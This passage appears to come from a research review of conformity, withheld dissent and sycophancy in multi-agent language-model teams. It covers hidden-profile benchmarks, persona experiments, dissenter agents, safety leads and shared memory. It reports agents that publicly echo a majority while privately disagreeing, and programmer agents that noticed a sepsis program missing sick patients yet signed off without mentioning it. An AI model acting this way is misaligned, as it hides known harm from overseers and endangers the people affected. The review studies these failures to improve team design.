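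Simhi and colleagues estimated *a* and *b* from how often pairs changed state, then compared the predicted curve with actual agreement. The prediction was off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 when they assumed a constant rate of agreement. Letting the chances depend on the previous two turns reduced the error only to 6.3. The simple model is therefore a fair approximation, though its error is not small.

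The model describes how fast pairs converge but doesn't explain why. The chance *b* combines the effects of good arguments, deference, second thoughts and agents drifting from their assigned view back to the one they would hold anyway. This drift could matter because both agents are copies of one model, and the opposing instructions often failed to make them disagree even at the start. The prompt also told agents that it is "natural and good to revise" a position in response to strong arguments, and the experiment had no control condition without a peer.

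The model can also miss changes of mind. In 48% of Ministral's conversations, both agents switched choices in the same turn at least once. If they disagreed beforehand, each adopted the other's choice, and the model counts the pair as still disagreeing.

It also treats all pairs alike, which does not fit the Gemma results. About 61% of the Gemma conversations that began in disagreement also ended in disagreement. On several topics, Gemma's internal readings split into a group that moved towards agreement and a larger group that hardly moved.

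A mixture like this can produce the same curve as a uniform population. Suppose half of all pairs never agree, while the other half have a 40% chance of agreeing at each turn and never disagree again once they do. Agreement rises to 20%, 32% and 39.2%, and levels off at 50%. A single population with *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.20 gives the same percentages, although its pairs keep moving in and out of agreement. To tell the two apart, researchers have to track whether individual pairs that agreed later disagree.

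## Teams that withhold dissent, and when they recover

When most of a team starts out wrong, recovery depends on whether the few members with the right answer speak up, and whether the others reconsider when they do.

Psychologists test this in people with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives the example of three people choosing between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore knows four facts for B and three for A, and prefers B.

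In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. When every student read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the most good points. When the facts were divided so that most students started out preferring someone else, only 18% of the groups chose that candidate, although the students knew that the others might have different information. In one version, support for the wrong favourite rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. All seven groups that chose the best candidate when the facts were divided happened to include at least two members who preferred that candidate from the start.

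Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, but when they split members' preferences between the two weaker candidates, only 2 of 17 groups chose the best candidate. Disagreement seems to help only if it brings out new facts. In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis that also found groups dwell on what everyone already knows.

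### Language models with hidden facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, the 65 tasks that Liu and colleagues later used. In one task, four agents decide where to send people in an emergency. East Town looks best because it has shelter and volunteers and can be reached through a tunnel. One agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and another knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Each fact seems harmless alone, but together they suggest that nobody can get through the tunnel.

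Across 15 models, teams that talked freely were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents could use the facts once they had them. When the program made every agent disclose everything in its first message, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Asking agents to share everything helped less, raising accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%.

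Weaker teams often settled on an answer early, with remarks like "I agree—let's choose East Town". In a stronger team, an agent wrote, "Your point about the dam is new to me". Like a spoken "oh", that sentence signals that the agent has just learned something, and it shows the others that they didn't all start with the same information.

### When a correct minority grows

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model what happens to the few agents that start with the right answer. In every round, each agent gives a public answer that the others see. A separate call asks for its private answer, which they never see. The model uses three rates:

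- *Withholding rate, c.* When an agent's last private answer contradicts the majority it sees, *c* is the chance that it publicly states the majority's answer.
- *Internalisation rate, a.* When an agent does this, *a* is the chance that its private answer moves to the majority's answer too.
- *Net correction rate, γ.* Agents that state their own answer may reconsider when others disagree. If *u* is the rate at which they switch from wrong to right and *v* the rate from right to wrong, γ = *u* − *v*. Both are the rates for an agent that sees only disagreement, and the model scales them down when it sees less.

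This makes *c* broader than ordinary withholding, because it also counts agents that have changed their minds since the last round. Only a share 1 − *a* of these cases involves an agent that says one thing but still gives a different answer in private.

Suppose that a small share *Z* of a large team privately holds the right answer, so that every one of these agents sees a wrong majority. In one round:

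1. A share *cZ* of the team withholds the right answer, and *caZ* also lose it in private.
2. The other (1 − *c*)*Z* state the right answer, but the disagreement makes (1 − *c*)*vZ* of them switch to the wrong one.
3. The rest of the team sees the right answer in a share (1 − *c*)*Z* of the messages, which leads about (1 − *c*)*uZ* to adopt it.

Adding these up gives

*Z*(*t*+1) = [1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ] *Z*(*t*)

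The minority grows if the growth factor in brackets is above 1, which requires (1 − *c*)γ > *ca*. Solving for *c* gives the threshold

*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

For *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The table follows 100 agents with the right answer in a team of 10,000, with *u* = 0.7 and *v* = 0.1.

| | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 100 | 100 |
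| Withhold the answer and lose it in private | −20 | −35 |
| State the answer but then switch | −6 | −3 |
| Adopt the answer after seeing it | +42 | +21 |
| Right after one round | 116 | 83 |

The growth factors are therefore 1.16 and 0.83. After three rounds, the minority would have about 156 members in the first team and 57 in the second. Withholding hurts a team because some agents that withhold the right answer later lose it, and because the other agents never see it.

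The derivation assumes a large team and a tiny minority. Mansuri and colleagues' teams had only four or five agents, so a single dissenter made up a quarter or a fifth of the team. The threshold is therefore at best a rough guide to when those teams recover.

### Nine models on a hiring panel

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on an invented hiring panel of five agents. The agents compare two candidates by counting equally weighted positive findings from reference checks. All five read a briefing with one finding for the stronger candidate and three for the weaker. Each "informed" agent also holds four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Each of the other agents holds two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. The table shows the counts for a panel with one informed agent.

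| What an agent can see | Stronger candidate | Weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent at the start | 5 | 4 |
| Any other agent at the start | 3 | 4 |
| All the findings together | 13 | 8 |

The panels had between zero and three informed agents. The agents first answered blind, then had three rounds of discussion. In each round, an agent publicly recommended a candidate and could disclose one of its private findings. Mansuri and colleagues measured the gain from discussion as the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the blind majority.

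The experiment tested nine models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, under three sets of instructions. The first told agents to state their honest answer, adding that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". The second gave no instruction about dissent. The third told agents that the team valued agreement and that they would be evaluated on cohesion as well as correctness.

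The gain shrank as withholding rose towards the threshold, and was about zero beyond it. Telling agents to be honest reduced withholding and increased the gain. Mansuri and colleagues had estimated the rates from the same discussions whose gains they were explaining, so they repeated the analysis with rates from half of the tasks and gains from the other half. The settings stayed in much the same order.

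The model was better at ranking teams than at predicting how often they would recover. Teams with a wrong blind majority recovered more often than it predicted, usually when members shared their private findings. The model leaves out this sharing, since its agents respond only to each other's answers. This is a serious omission for a hidden profile task, where the aim is to pool facts.

Much of what counts as withholding in the model did not involve hiding a different view. When reasoning models went along with the majority, the findings they could see mostly favoured the majority's candidate, and they usually chose that candidate in their private answers too. Public and private answers differed mainly in GPT-4o mini and when the instructions stressed cohesion.

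### Forcing agents to speak or to conform

To test whether withholding causes the loss, Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions and then controlled withholding in four models. In one condition, the program replaced every public answer with the agent's private one, so *c* was 0. In another, it replaced every public answer with the majority answer the agent saw, so *c* was 1.

Forcing agents to repeat the majority nearly eliminated the gain. This follows partly from the setup, because agents that always repeat the majority can't publicly overturn it. Publishing the private answers is the more informative test, and it helped only GPT-4o mini. In the other three models, public and private answers already matched, so there was almost no hidden dissent to reveal. Telling such a team to be honest can help only if it also changes how its agents reach their private answers.

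Other setups produce far more hidden dissent. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, placed 20 agents in discussions of social norms, such as returning to the office five days a week, and gave 16 of them a private objection. Depending on the model, 64–94% of the objectors did not publicly oppose the norm. Without the instruction to fit in and the suggestion that most others approved, 52–92% still did not. These rates are hard to compare with Mansuri and colleagues' because YS counted neutral statements as conforming and scored them by keywords. The objectors were also withholding an opinion the prompt had given them, not one they had reached from evidence.

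YS then inserted a message in which an open dissenter asked whether anyone else had doubts. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. A single dissenter therefore seldom led the silent majority to speak, even though the majority agreed with the dissenter.

### Diagnoses, documents and HiddenBench

Mansuri and colleagues also divided clues among agents in three existing benchmarks. On HiddenBench and on MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses, the gain again fell as withholding rose relative to the threshold. On MuSiQue, where agents combine facts from several documents, there was no clear relation. Agents switched from right to wrong more readily than from wrong to right, so γ was negative and the threshold was zero. The model predicts no recovery in this case, but discussion still helped a little.

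Free-text answers may explain this. On the hiring panel, every wrong agent backs the same candidate. Wrong answers to an open question can differ, so a few matching right answers may form the largest group. The disclosed documents also stay visible to everyone. Mansuri and colleagues show that the threshold formula still holds with more than two options, but that a split among the wrong answers lets a team recover at higher withholding rates. The two-candidate panel is therefore the hardest case for a correct minority.

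Agents also withheld more dissent when their evidence was weaker. They withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option, and most on MedEInst, where even the crucial clue is weak compared with the shared description of the patient. The benchmark affected withholding about as much as the instructions did, so an agent may go along with the majority simply because its evidence gives it little reason to object.

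The gains on HiddenBench were large, although free discussion had done badly there. The format probably helped, since every reply had a line for disclosing a clue. Li and colleagues tested a similar routine. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The routine combines disclosure with criticism, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

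### Why switching reasoning off helped

Mansuri and colleagues reran the hiring panel on six models with reasoning switched off, or set to its lowest level for Gemini. All six gained more from discussion than they did with reasoning on. With reasoning on, γ was lower and *a* was higher or unchanged. A lower γ and a higher *a* each lower the threshold.

For example, if *a* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and γ fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold would drop from 0.55 to 0.20. At a withholding rate of 0.4, the growth factor would fall from 1.16 to 0.80, so the correct minority would shrink even though the agents withheld dissent no more often than before.

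Selective disclosure could explain this even if reasoning does not make agents timid. Reasoning models mostly disclosed findings that supported their own choice, and such a biased selection can mislead agents that count correctly. Suppose that a panel has one informed agent and that every agent discloses a finding for the candidate it currently prefers. The informed agent starts with a count of 5–4 for the stronger candidate. The other four agents each add a finding for the weaker one, which makes the count 5–8. If the informed agent follows its instructions and counts carefully, it will switch to the wrong candidate, in private as well as in public. The others' counts go from 3–4 to 4–7, so they have even less reason to reconsider.

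GPT-4o mini was more likely than the reasoning models to disclose enough evidence to settle the question. It was worse at using that evidence but gained more from discussion.

Reasoning has the opposite effect when an agent can solve the problem alone, because it lets the agent check its peers' answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials when they answered at once, and in 6.7% when they reasoned first. In a hidden profile, an agent's own facts favor the wrong answer, so checking them will usually confirm its mistake.

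Reasoning models may also reconsider less in general. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, Qwen3-8B with reasoning changed 2.2–6.1% of its answers, compared with 42–90% for models of similar size without reasoning. This stability is useful if the model is usually right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports closer agreement after one round of debate for the same reasoning model than for Qwen2.5-7B (0.983 compared with 0.911, where 1 is complete agreement). But these are different models, and the reasoning model was also far more accurate alone, so some of the extra agreement may just reflect correct answers.

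A team can therefore voice all its dissent and still not recover. If no agent withholds anything, *c* is 0 and the growth factor is 1 + γ. The correct minority then stays the same size if γ is 0 and shrinks if γ is negative. Telling agents to be honest can lower *c*, but if they don't reconsider their answers, or reconsider them badly, the team also needs new evidence or a better way of weighing it.

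### Silence in free discussion

The agents in Mansuri and colleagues' study had to name a candidate in every round, so they could withhold dissent only by naming the majority's candidate. In an open chat, an agent can also withhold dissent by changing the subject.

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three of them kept asserting a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the other agents for a private answer. When three agents asserted the false answer, those that privately gave the true one endorsed the false one in 2.3% of their turns. They openly rejected it in only 61.9%, and mostly hedged or ignored it in the rest. Hedging or ignoring a false answer is also a form of withheld dissent, but a measure that needs a stated answer would miss it.

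Agents also kept quiet after they had adopted the false answer. Their private answer was false in 51.6% of turns, but they endorsed the false claim in the chat in only 19.7%. Some of Asch's students did the reverse, going along in public without being convinced. Someone who read only the chat would have underestimated how many agents had the wrong answer. Publishing private answers, as Mansuri and colleagues did, would have made the error visible but also shown agents who had not adopted it more support for it.

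In one round, an agent's chance of adopting the false answer rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent held it to 66% when five or more did. The number of attackers was the same throughout, so the ordinary agents apparently passed the error on, even though they seldom endorsed it outright. Agents that adopted the false answer earlier may also have faced more persuasive arguments or questions that were easier to get wrong, which would have made their peers more likely to adopt it too.

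### What a private answer measures

Mansuri and colleagues don't treat an agent's private answer as a belief, since it is another output from a similar prompt, with a line saying that nobody else will see the answer. The private answer can also depend on how the researchers ask for it. When agents gave their public and private answers in a single reply, the private answer was less likely to have moved to the majority's, which changed the estimate of *a* more than the estimate of *c*.

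The experiment can't show that agents come to believe what they have said, as the name "internalisation" suggests, because the call for the private answer doesn't include the public answer that the agent gives in the same round. Both answers may change because the agent has read the same messages and findings.

Huang and colleagues' data come closer to showing that agents concede before they change their private answers. Among agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim gave it as their private answer after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. But the concession may not have caused the private change, since an agent that was already wavering might do both.

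To test whether a private answer merely summarises the discussion, they also asked the same agents for their own view, separately from the group's conclusion. Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed false, so the agents mostly gave the false answer as their own. Even so, Ni and Zou's experiments suggest that an agent can give a wrong answer while still representing a premise that leads to the right one.

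The net correction rate is also limited because it measures how answers changed, not why. Mansuri and colleagues did not run a control without peers, and GPT-4o mini's private answers changed whether or not it saw any dissent. Agents reconsidered in proportion to the dissent they saw, as the model assumes, in only a minority of settings. Some of γ may therefore reflect second thoughts, like those of Shu's judges, and some may reflect responses to new findings. Researchers could separate these by rerunning each round twice, once with no new information and once with the disclosed findings but no recommendations.

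## Agents given the role of peacemaker, critic or safety lead

Telling a whole team to be honest helps only if some agents are holding back an objection. Designers can also give agents different roles, for example by making some agreeable and others firm, or telling one to object.

### Peacemakers and troublemakers

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) varied how agreeable each debater was. Two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B, debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Some debates had a judge, another model that read the arguments and had to pick one debater's answer.

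The personas ran from level 1, the "troublemaker", to level 8, the "peacemaker". The peacemaker was prompted to please the other agents even if that made it less accurate. The troublemaker was prompted to put accuracy first and not to change its views just to please others. It was not told to object, so it could agree with its partner when it thought the partner was right.

Yao and colleagues used three measures:

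- *Sycophancy score.* After each disagreement, GPT-5 mini rates from 0 to 100 how far an agent echoes the others instead of reasoning independently. The score is the average rating.
- *Negative agreement rate.* This is meant to show how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement. The printed formula counts something slightly different, namely how often the right answer disappears from the whole group by the next round.
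- *Disagreement collapse rate.* Among debates that begin with a disagreement and at least one right answer, this is the share that don't end with every agent right. In debates with a judge, it is the share in which the judge picks a wrong answer.

"Collapse" is a misleading name because the rate includes debates in which the agents never stop disagreeing. For example, a debate counts as a collapse if three agents start and finish split two to one in favour of the right answer, even though a majority vote would be correct.

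Even so, the rates for two-agent debates without a judge were poor. They were 55–63% on MMLU-Pro and 80–86% on CommonsenseQA, whereas choosing between the two initial answers at random would be wrong half the time. With a judge, the rates were 36–46%. Part of that improvement comes from how the rate is defined, because a judge has to choose an answer and no debate can end unresolved.

The researchers then tried every combination of personas. The table shows the accuracy of two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA.

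| Debaters | No persona | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

When both agents were Qwen, two peacemakers did worst. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers did best. With one Llama and two Qwen agents, the best team had one peacemaker and two troublemakers. Personas mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations of Qwen and Llama differed by 5.9 percentage points.

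Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two personas, so that debates have some tension but can still reach a conclusion. The evidence against using a team of peacemakers is stronger than that for any particular mixture. In the table, the best combinations scored at most about one point higher than using no persona. The researchers picked them from 45 or 81 combinations using the same questions, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain. Qwen answering alone scored 85.50%, higher than any pair in the table.

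Across the CommonsenseQA settings, debaters' sycophancy scores correlated strongly with their negative agreement rates (0.902). Some of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others. Judges' sycophancy correlated less strongly with collapse (0.639), and could account for about 41% of the variation in collapse between settings (0.639 squared).

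But when the researchers prompted judges to be either more or less agreeable, their accuracy hardly changed. This may be because a judge has to choose between debaters, so an instruction to please everyone gives it no reason to prefer either. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy causes judges to choose wrong answers.

### Agents that swap answers

Agreeable agents can also take longer to agree. In *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025), GPT-4o debated GPT-4o mini for up to five rounds on six sets of questions, and the debates lasted 2.4 to 3.3 rounds on average. In one question, Kristin takes her son Justin to visit her mother, Carol, and the agents had to say how Carol is related to Justin. One agent answered "grandmother" and the other "mother". After reading each other's answers, each agent switched to the other's answer, so they still disagreed.

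Such swaps made up only 10–15% of the sycophancy that Pitre and colleagues observed. In most of the other cases, the agents settled on a wrong answer within one or two rounds and gave almost identical explanations. Most of the sycophancy in this study was therefore the quick consensus other researchers found, and only the swaps clearly lengthened a debate.

A simple calculation shows why both can happen. Suppose that two agents disagree and that each adopts the other's answer with probability *q*, independently of what the other does. They agree after the exchange only if exactly one of them switches:

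P(agree) = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The chance that two agents agree in any one exchange is 50% when *q* is 0.5, so they need two exchanges on average. The chance is 18% both for two very stubborn agents (*q* = 0.1) and for two very deferential ones (*q* = 0.9), so either pair needs between five and six exchanges on average.

Agents can swap answers only when they write at the same time and have no majority to join. In Shu's panel of seven judges, most dissenters faced a majority that kept its answer, so deferring to it ended the disagreement at once. Taking turns would also prevent a swap, since the second agent would see that the first had already changed its answer.

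Other debates run long because agents interpret the question differently. Pitre and colleagues manually analyzed wrong answers and failures to agree, and attributed half to agents misunderstanding the prompt and another 40% to ambiguous instructions. Their system, CONSENSAGENT, detects when agents stall, swap answers or copy each other's explanations. A specially trained model then rewrites the question, typically expanding it from about 30 words to about 100.

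On KITAB, a set of questions with several constraints to satisfy, a mixed team scored 80% with the full system and 63% without question rewriting. Agents usually agreed within one or two rounds of receiving the rewritten question. But the rewriting model is given only the original question, so it can't respond to anything the agents said. The improvement may come mostly from a clearer question, which would help even agents that were not deferring to each other.

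### A dissenter on a medical team

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) appointed a dissenter called the Catfish Agent. In their system, a moderator recruits several copies of a model as medical specialists. The specialists give their initial diagnoses and, unlike agents in a standard debate, can then choose whether to comment. The researchers call it "silent agreement" when nobody does. The Catfish Agent objects when it finds weak reasoning or hasty consensus, and it objects more forcefully the more readily the others agree.

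In one example, a woman has kidney disease and high blood pressure, and the specialists lean towards replacing her diuretic with a newer drug. The Catfish Agent, acting as a kidney specialist, objects that this would not directly treat her blood pressure and that her potassium could rise too far. It suggests adding amlodipine, and the team adopts the suggestion. Her blood pressure and potassium were already given in the question, but the objection gives the team a reason to look at them again.

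On 100 hard medical exam questions, GPT-4o teams answered 36% correctly without the Catfish Agent and 50% with it. Among questions of intermediate difficulty, silent agreement fell from 21 of 34 to 6 of 35. This drop is unsurprising, because the system adds an agent whose job is to speak and asks others to respond. With so few questions, the gain in accuracy is only just larger than chance would readily produce. Wang and colleagues also did not test a team with an extra specialist who had no orders to dissent, so the gain might come from having another reviewer.

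Evidence on other critic agents is similarly modest. In *MADRA* (2025), a system that checks whether a household robot's tasks are safe, removing the critic lowered performance by about 5%. In *MADA-RL* (2026), critics trained for the role corrected 19.6% of wrong answers, more than models given the role without that training, but the training had no statistically significant effect on final accuracy.

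### Dissent that keeps the premise

An agent can obey an order to object without questioning anything important. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) had five copies of a model discuss a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, as if it were settled. After four turns, Arman gave them an authoritative correction and measured how often the group accepted it within the remaining turns.

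In some discussions, the program instructed all agents to dissent for one turn, each by finding a different flaw in the consensus. The instruction contained no facts about the topic. The table shows how often groups accepted the correction in 310 discussions per condition.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No order to dissent | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Order at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
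| Order when replies became too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Permanent roles, including a contrarian | 35.8% | not tested |

The order helped GPT-4o mini, apparently by making the agents reconsider in light of a correction they already had. It did not help Gemini, although both models' replies became more varied afterwards. In a sample of 160 replies to the order, 94% of Gemini's kept the false premise and reworked the explanation for it, compared with 24% of GPT-4o mini's. For example, an agent in the lemon discussion could comply by disputing which ingredient cures cancer. Measuring only the variety of the arguments would therefore have wrongly suggested that the order worked on both models.

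The initial prompts encouraged agents to elaborate on the false claim, so Gemini may partly have been sticking to those instructions. The result for permanent roles doesn't show that contrarians do harm either, because the other four agents also had roles, including that of defending the mainstream view.

Some agents given the role of dissenter don't play it at all. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), a single model in each session played several characters who drafted a constitution for AI agents. Half of the 40 sessions included an adversary called the Hegemon. The Hegemon played by Z-AI's model voted against 94% of provisions, while Mistral's and Elephant's Hegemons never voted against any. Those two Hegemons' proposals were already cooperative before the debate began, so pressure from the other characters can't explain their failure to dissent.

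The drafts covered much the same themes with and without a Hegemon, even when the Hegemon did object. Its one vote out of six could not defeat a provision, and the other characters had little reason to compromise with it. A comparison of themes could miss changes in wording, but the result shows that researchers should check separately whether the dissenter dissents and whether anyone responds. With Qian's forced objections, the dissenter did dissent, but few answers changed.

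### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more and better thinking than people who played devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that devil's advocates can struggle to argue for views they don't hold and may raise only superficial objections, which may explain the difference.

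Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, everyone favoured the same option beforehand, while in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

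A later experiment, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006), gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile task with four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did better even when nobody initially preferred the best candidate, and better still when someone did. This result is more encouraging than Stasser and Titus's, where disagreement between supporters of two weaker candidates seldom helped.

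*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) summarises this research as showing that dissent helps such groups when participation is genuine. Genuine dissent may also help because people who really disagree often have different information or have weighed it differently, whereas a devil's advocate may know only what everyone else knows.

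Researchers could use language models to distinguish between these explanations. When blind answers split, they could have the agent that disagreed defend its own answer in some debates, and instruct an agent from the majority to defend that same answer in others. If the two agents argued equally well and had the same effect, it would not matter that one had been assigned its view.

Designers sometimes make an assigned dissenter sound agreeable. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a model played devil's advocate for people choosing a supplier. It was instructed to express agreement first, then gently give its own opinion or ask a question. This reproduces the "yes, but" of ordinary conversation, so someone counting agreement tokens could mistake the assigned dissenter for one of the group's most agreeable members.

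### One agent responsible for safety

A critic has to persuade others, whereas a safety lead can have the authority to fix a problem directly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and assigned one to each of eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and sending one home cost $500. Even with no false alarms, catching 27 cases would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients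 that the program treated.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, it was about 1 point below. On a second task, involving a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour when it works alone, or in a team on one task, therefore doesn't predict how safely it will act in another team.

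Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act on a problem that each would have dealt with alone. The programmers mostly kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Some agents saw the harm but signed off their work without mentioning it. Like "uh huh", their silence could look like acceptance.

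Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24.1 to 3.9 points once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed these behaviours rather than controlled them. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant.

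The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average change in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with the original team.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

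The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could edit any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and every programmer received it.

Group chat raised Mythos Preview's score on the sepsis task by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap on either task, even when the agents were told to look for safety problems in the whole program. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. Naming one responsible agent was far more effective on the sepsis task.

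The lead's failure on the recommender shows that authority alone is not enough. A lead can't fix a problem that nobody notices, and agents in the original teams noticed harm in only about 7% of recommender runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs. The document seems to have worked differently. On the sepsis task, it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably made the programmers more cautious when writing their own parts. This may be why the lead and the document worked best together.

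Because the two goals conflicted, a higher safety score also meant higher costs or fewer page views. The researchers treated the choice a single agent would make as the target. The lead and the document moved teams towards that choice but did not remove the conflict.

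## Keeping contradictions and different models in the discussion

Assigning a critic or a safety lead helps little if the software around the agents hides a disagreement before they start talking. Agents that work together over many sessions need a shared memory, and designers usually build it to be consistent. When two stored facts conflict, the memory keeps only one, such as the newer one, and the agents never see the other.

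### A memory that shows both facts

Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, compared such a memory with one that shows the agents both facts. Their memory stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, together with who wrote it and when. Two facts conflict if they give different objects for the same subject and relation, such as "Ana lives in Lisbon" and "Ana lives in Porto". The system answers a question in four steps:

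1. *Search.* The program looks for stored facts connected to the question.
2. *Rank.* It groups conflicting facts and ranks them, with current and newer facts first.
3. *Pass on.* It gives the agents either the top-ranked fact alone or all the conflicting facts, with their writers and a trust score for each.
4. *Debate.* Three copies of gpt-oss-120b debate for two rounds, and a judge writes the final answer.

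For each of 122 questions about long conversations, the researchers planted a false fact that contradicted the right answer. They dated it 30 days later, so a memory that favors newer facts would select the false one.

They scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

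F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, if the reference is "her sister Maria" and the agents answer "Maria", *P* is 1, *R* is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5.

Showing the agents both facts raised the average F1 from 0.116 to 0.456. The agents used almost the same number of model tokens, 11,550 per question compared with 11,318. They gave the planted answer to 7 questions instead of 22.

Avoiding the planted answers explains only part of the gain. The agents stopped giving the planted answer on 16 questions, which could raise the average by at most 0.13. The rest must come from questions where the agents had given another poor answer, probably because the memory had withheld the right one. The main comparison always used three agents, so it can't show how much the debate contributed.

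The consistent memory was also a weak baseline. In a related test, its top-ranked fact scored zero against the right answers when it ranked newer facts first, and 0.387 when it didn't. A better rule for choosing facts would probably have narrowed the gap.

### The search limit that hid the effect

Khan and colleagues decided in advance to limit the search to 40 facts. It chose them by how closely they were linked to the names in the question and how trusted they were, not by their relevance. Because a speaker's name can have many facts attached to it, the search often missed the relevant one. Among 51 questions with a planted contradiction, the search found the planted fact for 12 questions when limited to 40 facts, 27 when limited to 100, and 40 when limited to 200.

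When the search found no contradiction, both versions of the memory gave the agents the same prompt, so the gain on those 51 questions was only 0.084 with a limit of 40. On the 13 of them where a contradiction did reach the agents, the gain was 0.329, close to the later figure of 0.340. Raising the limit let the agents see more contradictions but didn't make the contradictions more useful to them. The cost hardly changed because a separate limit capped the text in the prompt.

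For questions with a planted contradiction, the lower limit made the effect look smaller by a factor of about four. The researchers write that the factor was eight, but they compare a set in which about half the questions had a planted contradiction with one in which they all did.

They also tested four other mechanisms from earlier work on memory by switching them off one at a time. The table shows how much each mechanism changed F1.

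| Mechanism | Limit of 40 | Limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Show conflicting facts | +0.043 | +0.340 |
| Screen new facts before storing them | −0.019 | −0.075 |
| Use facts' origins when choosing how to search | −0.002 | −0.096 |
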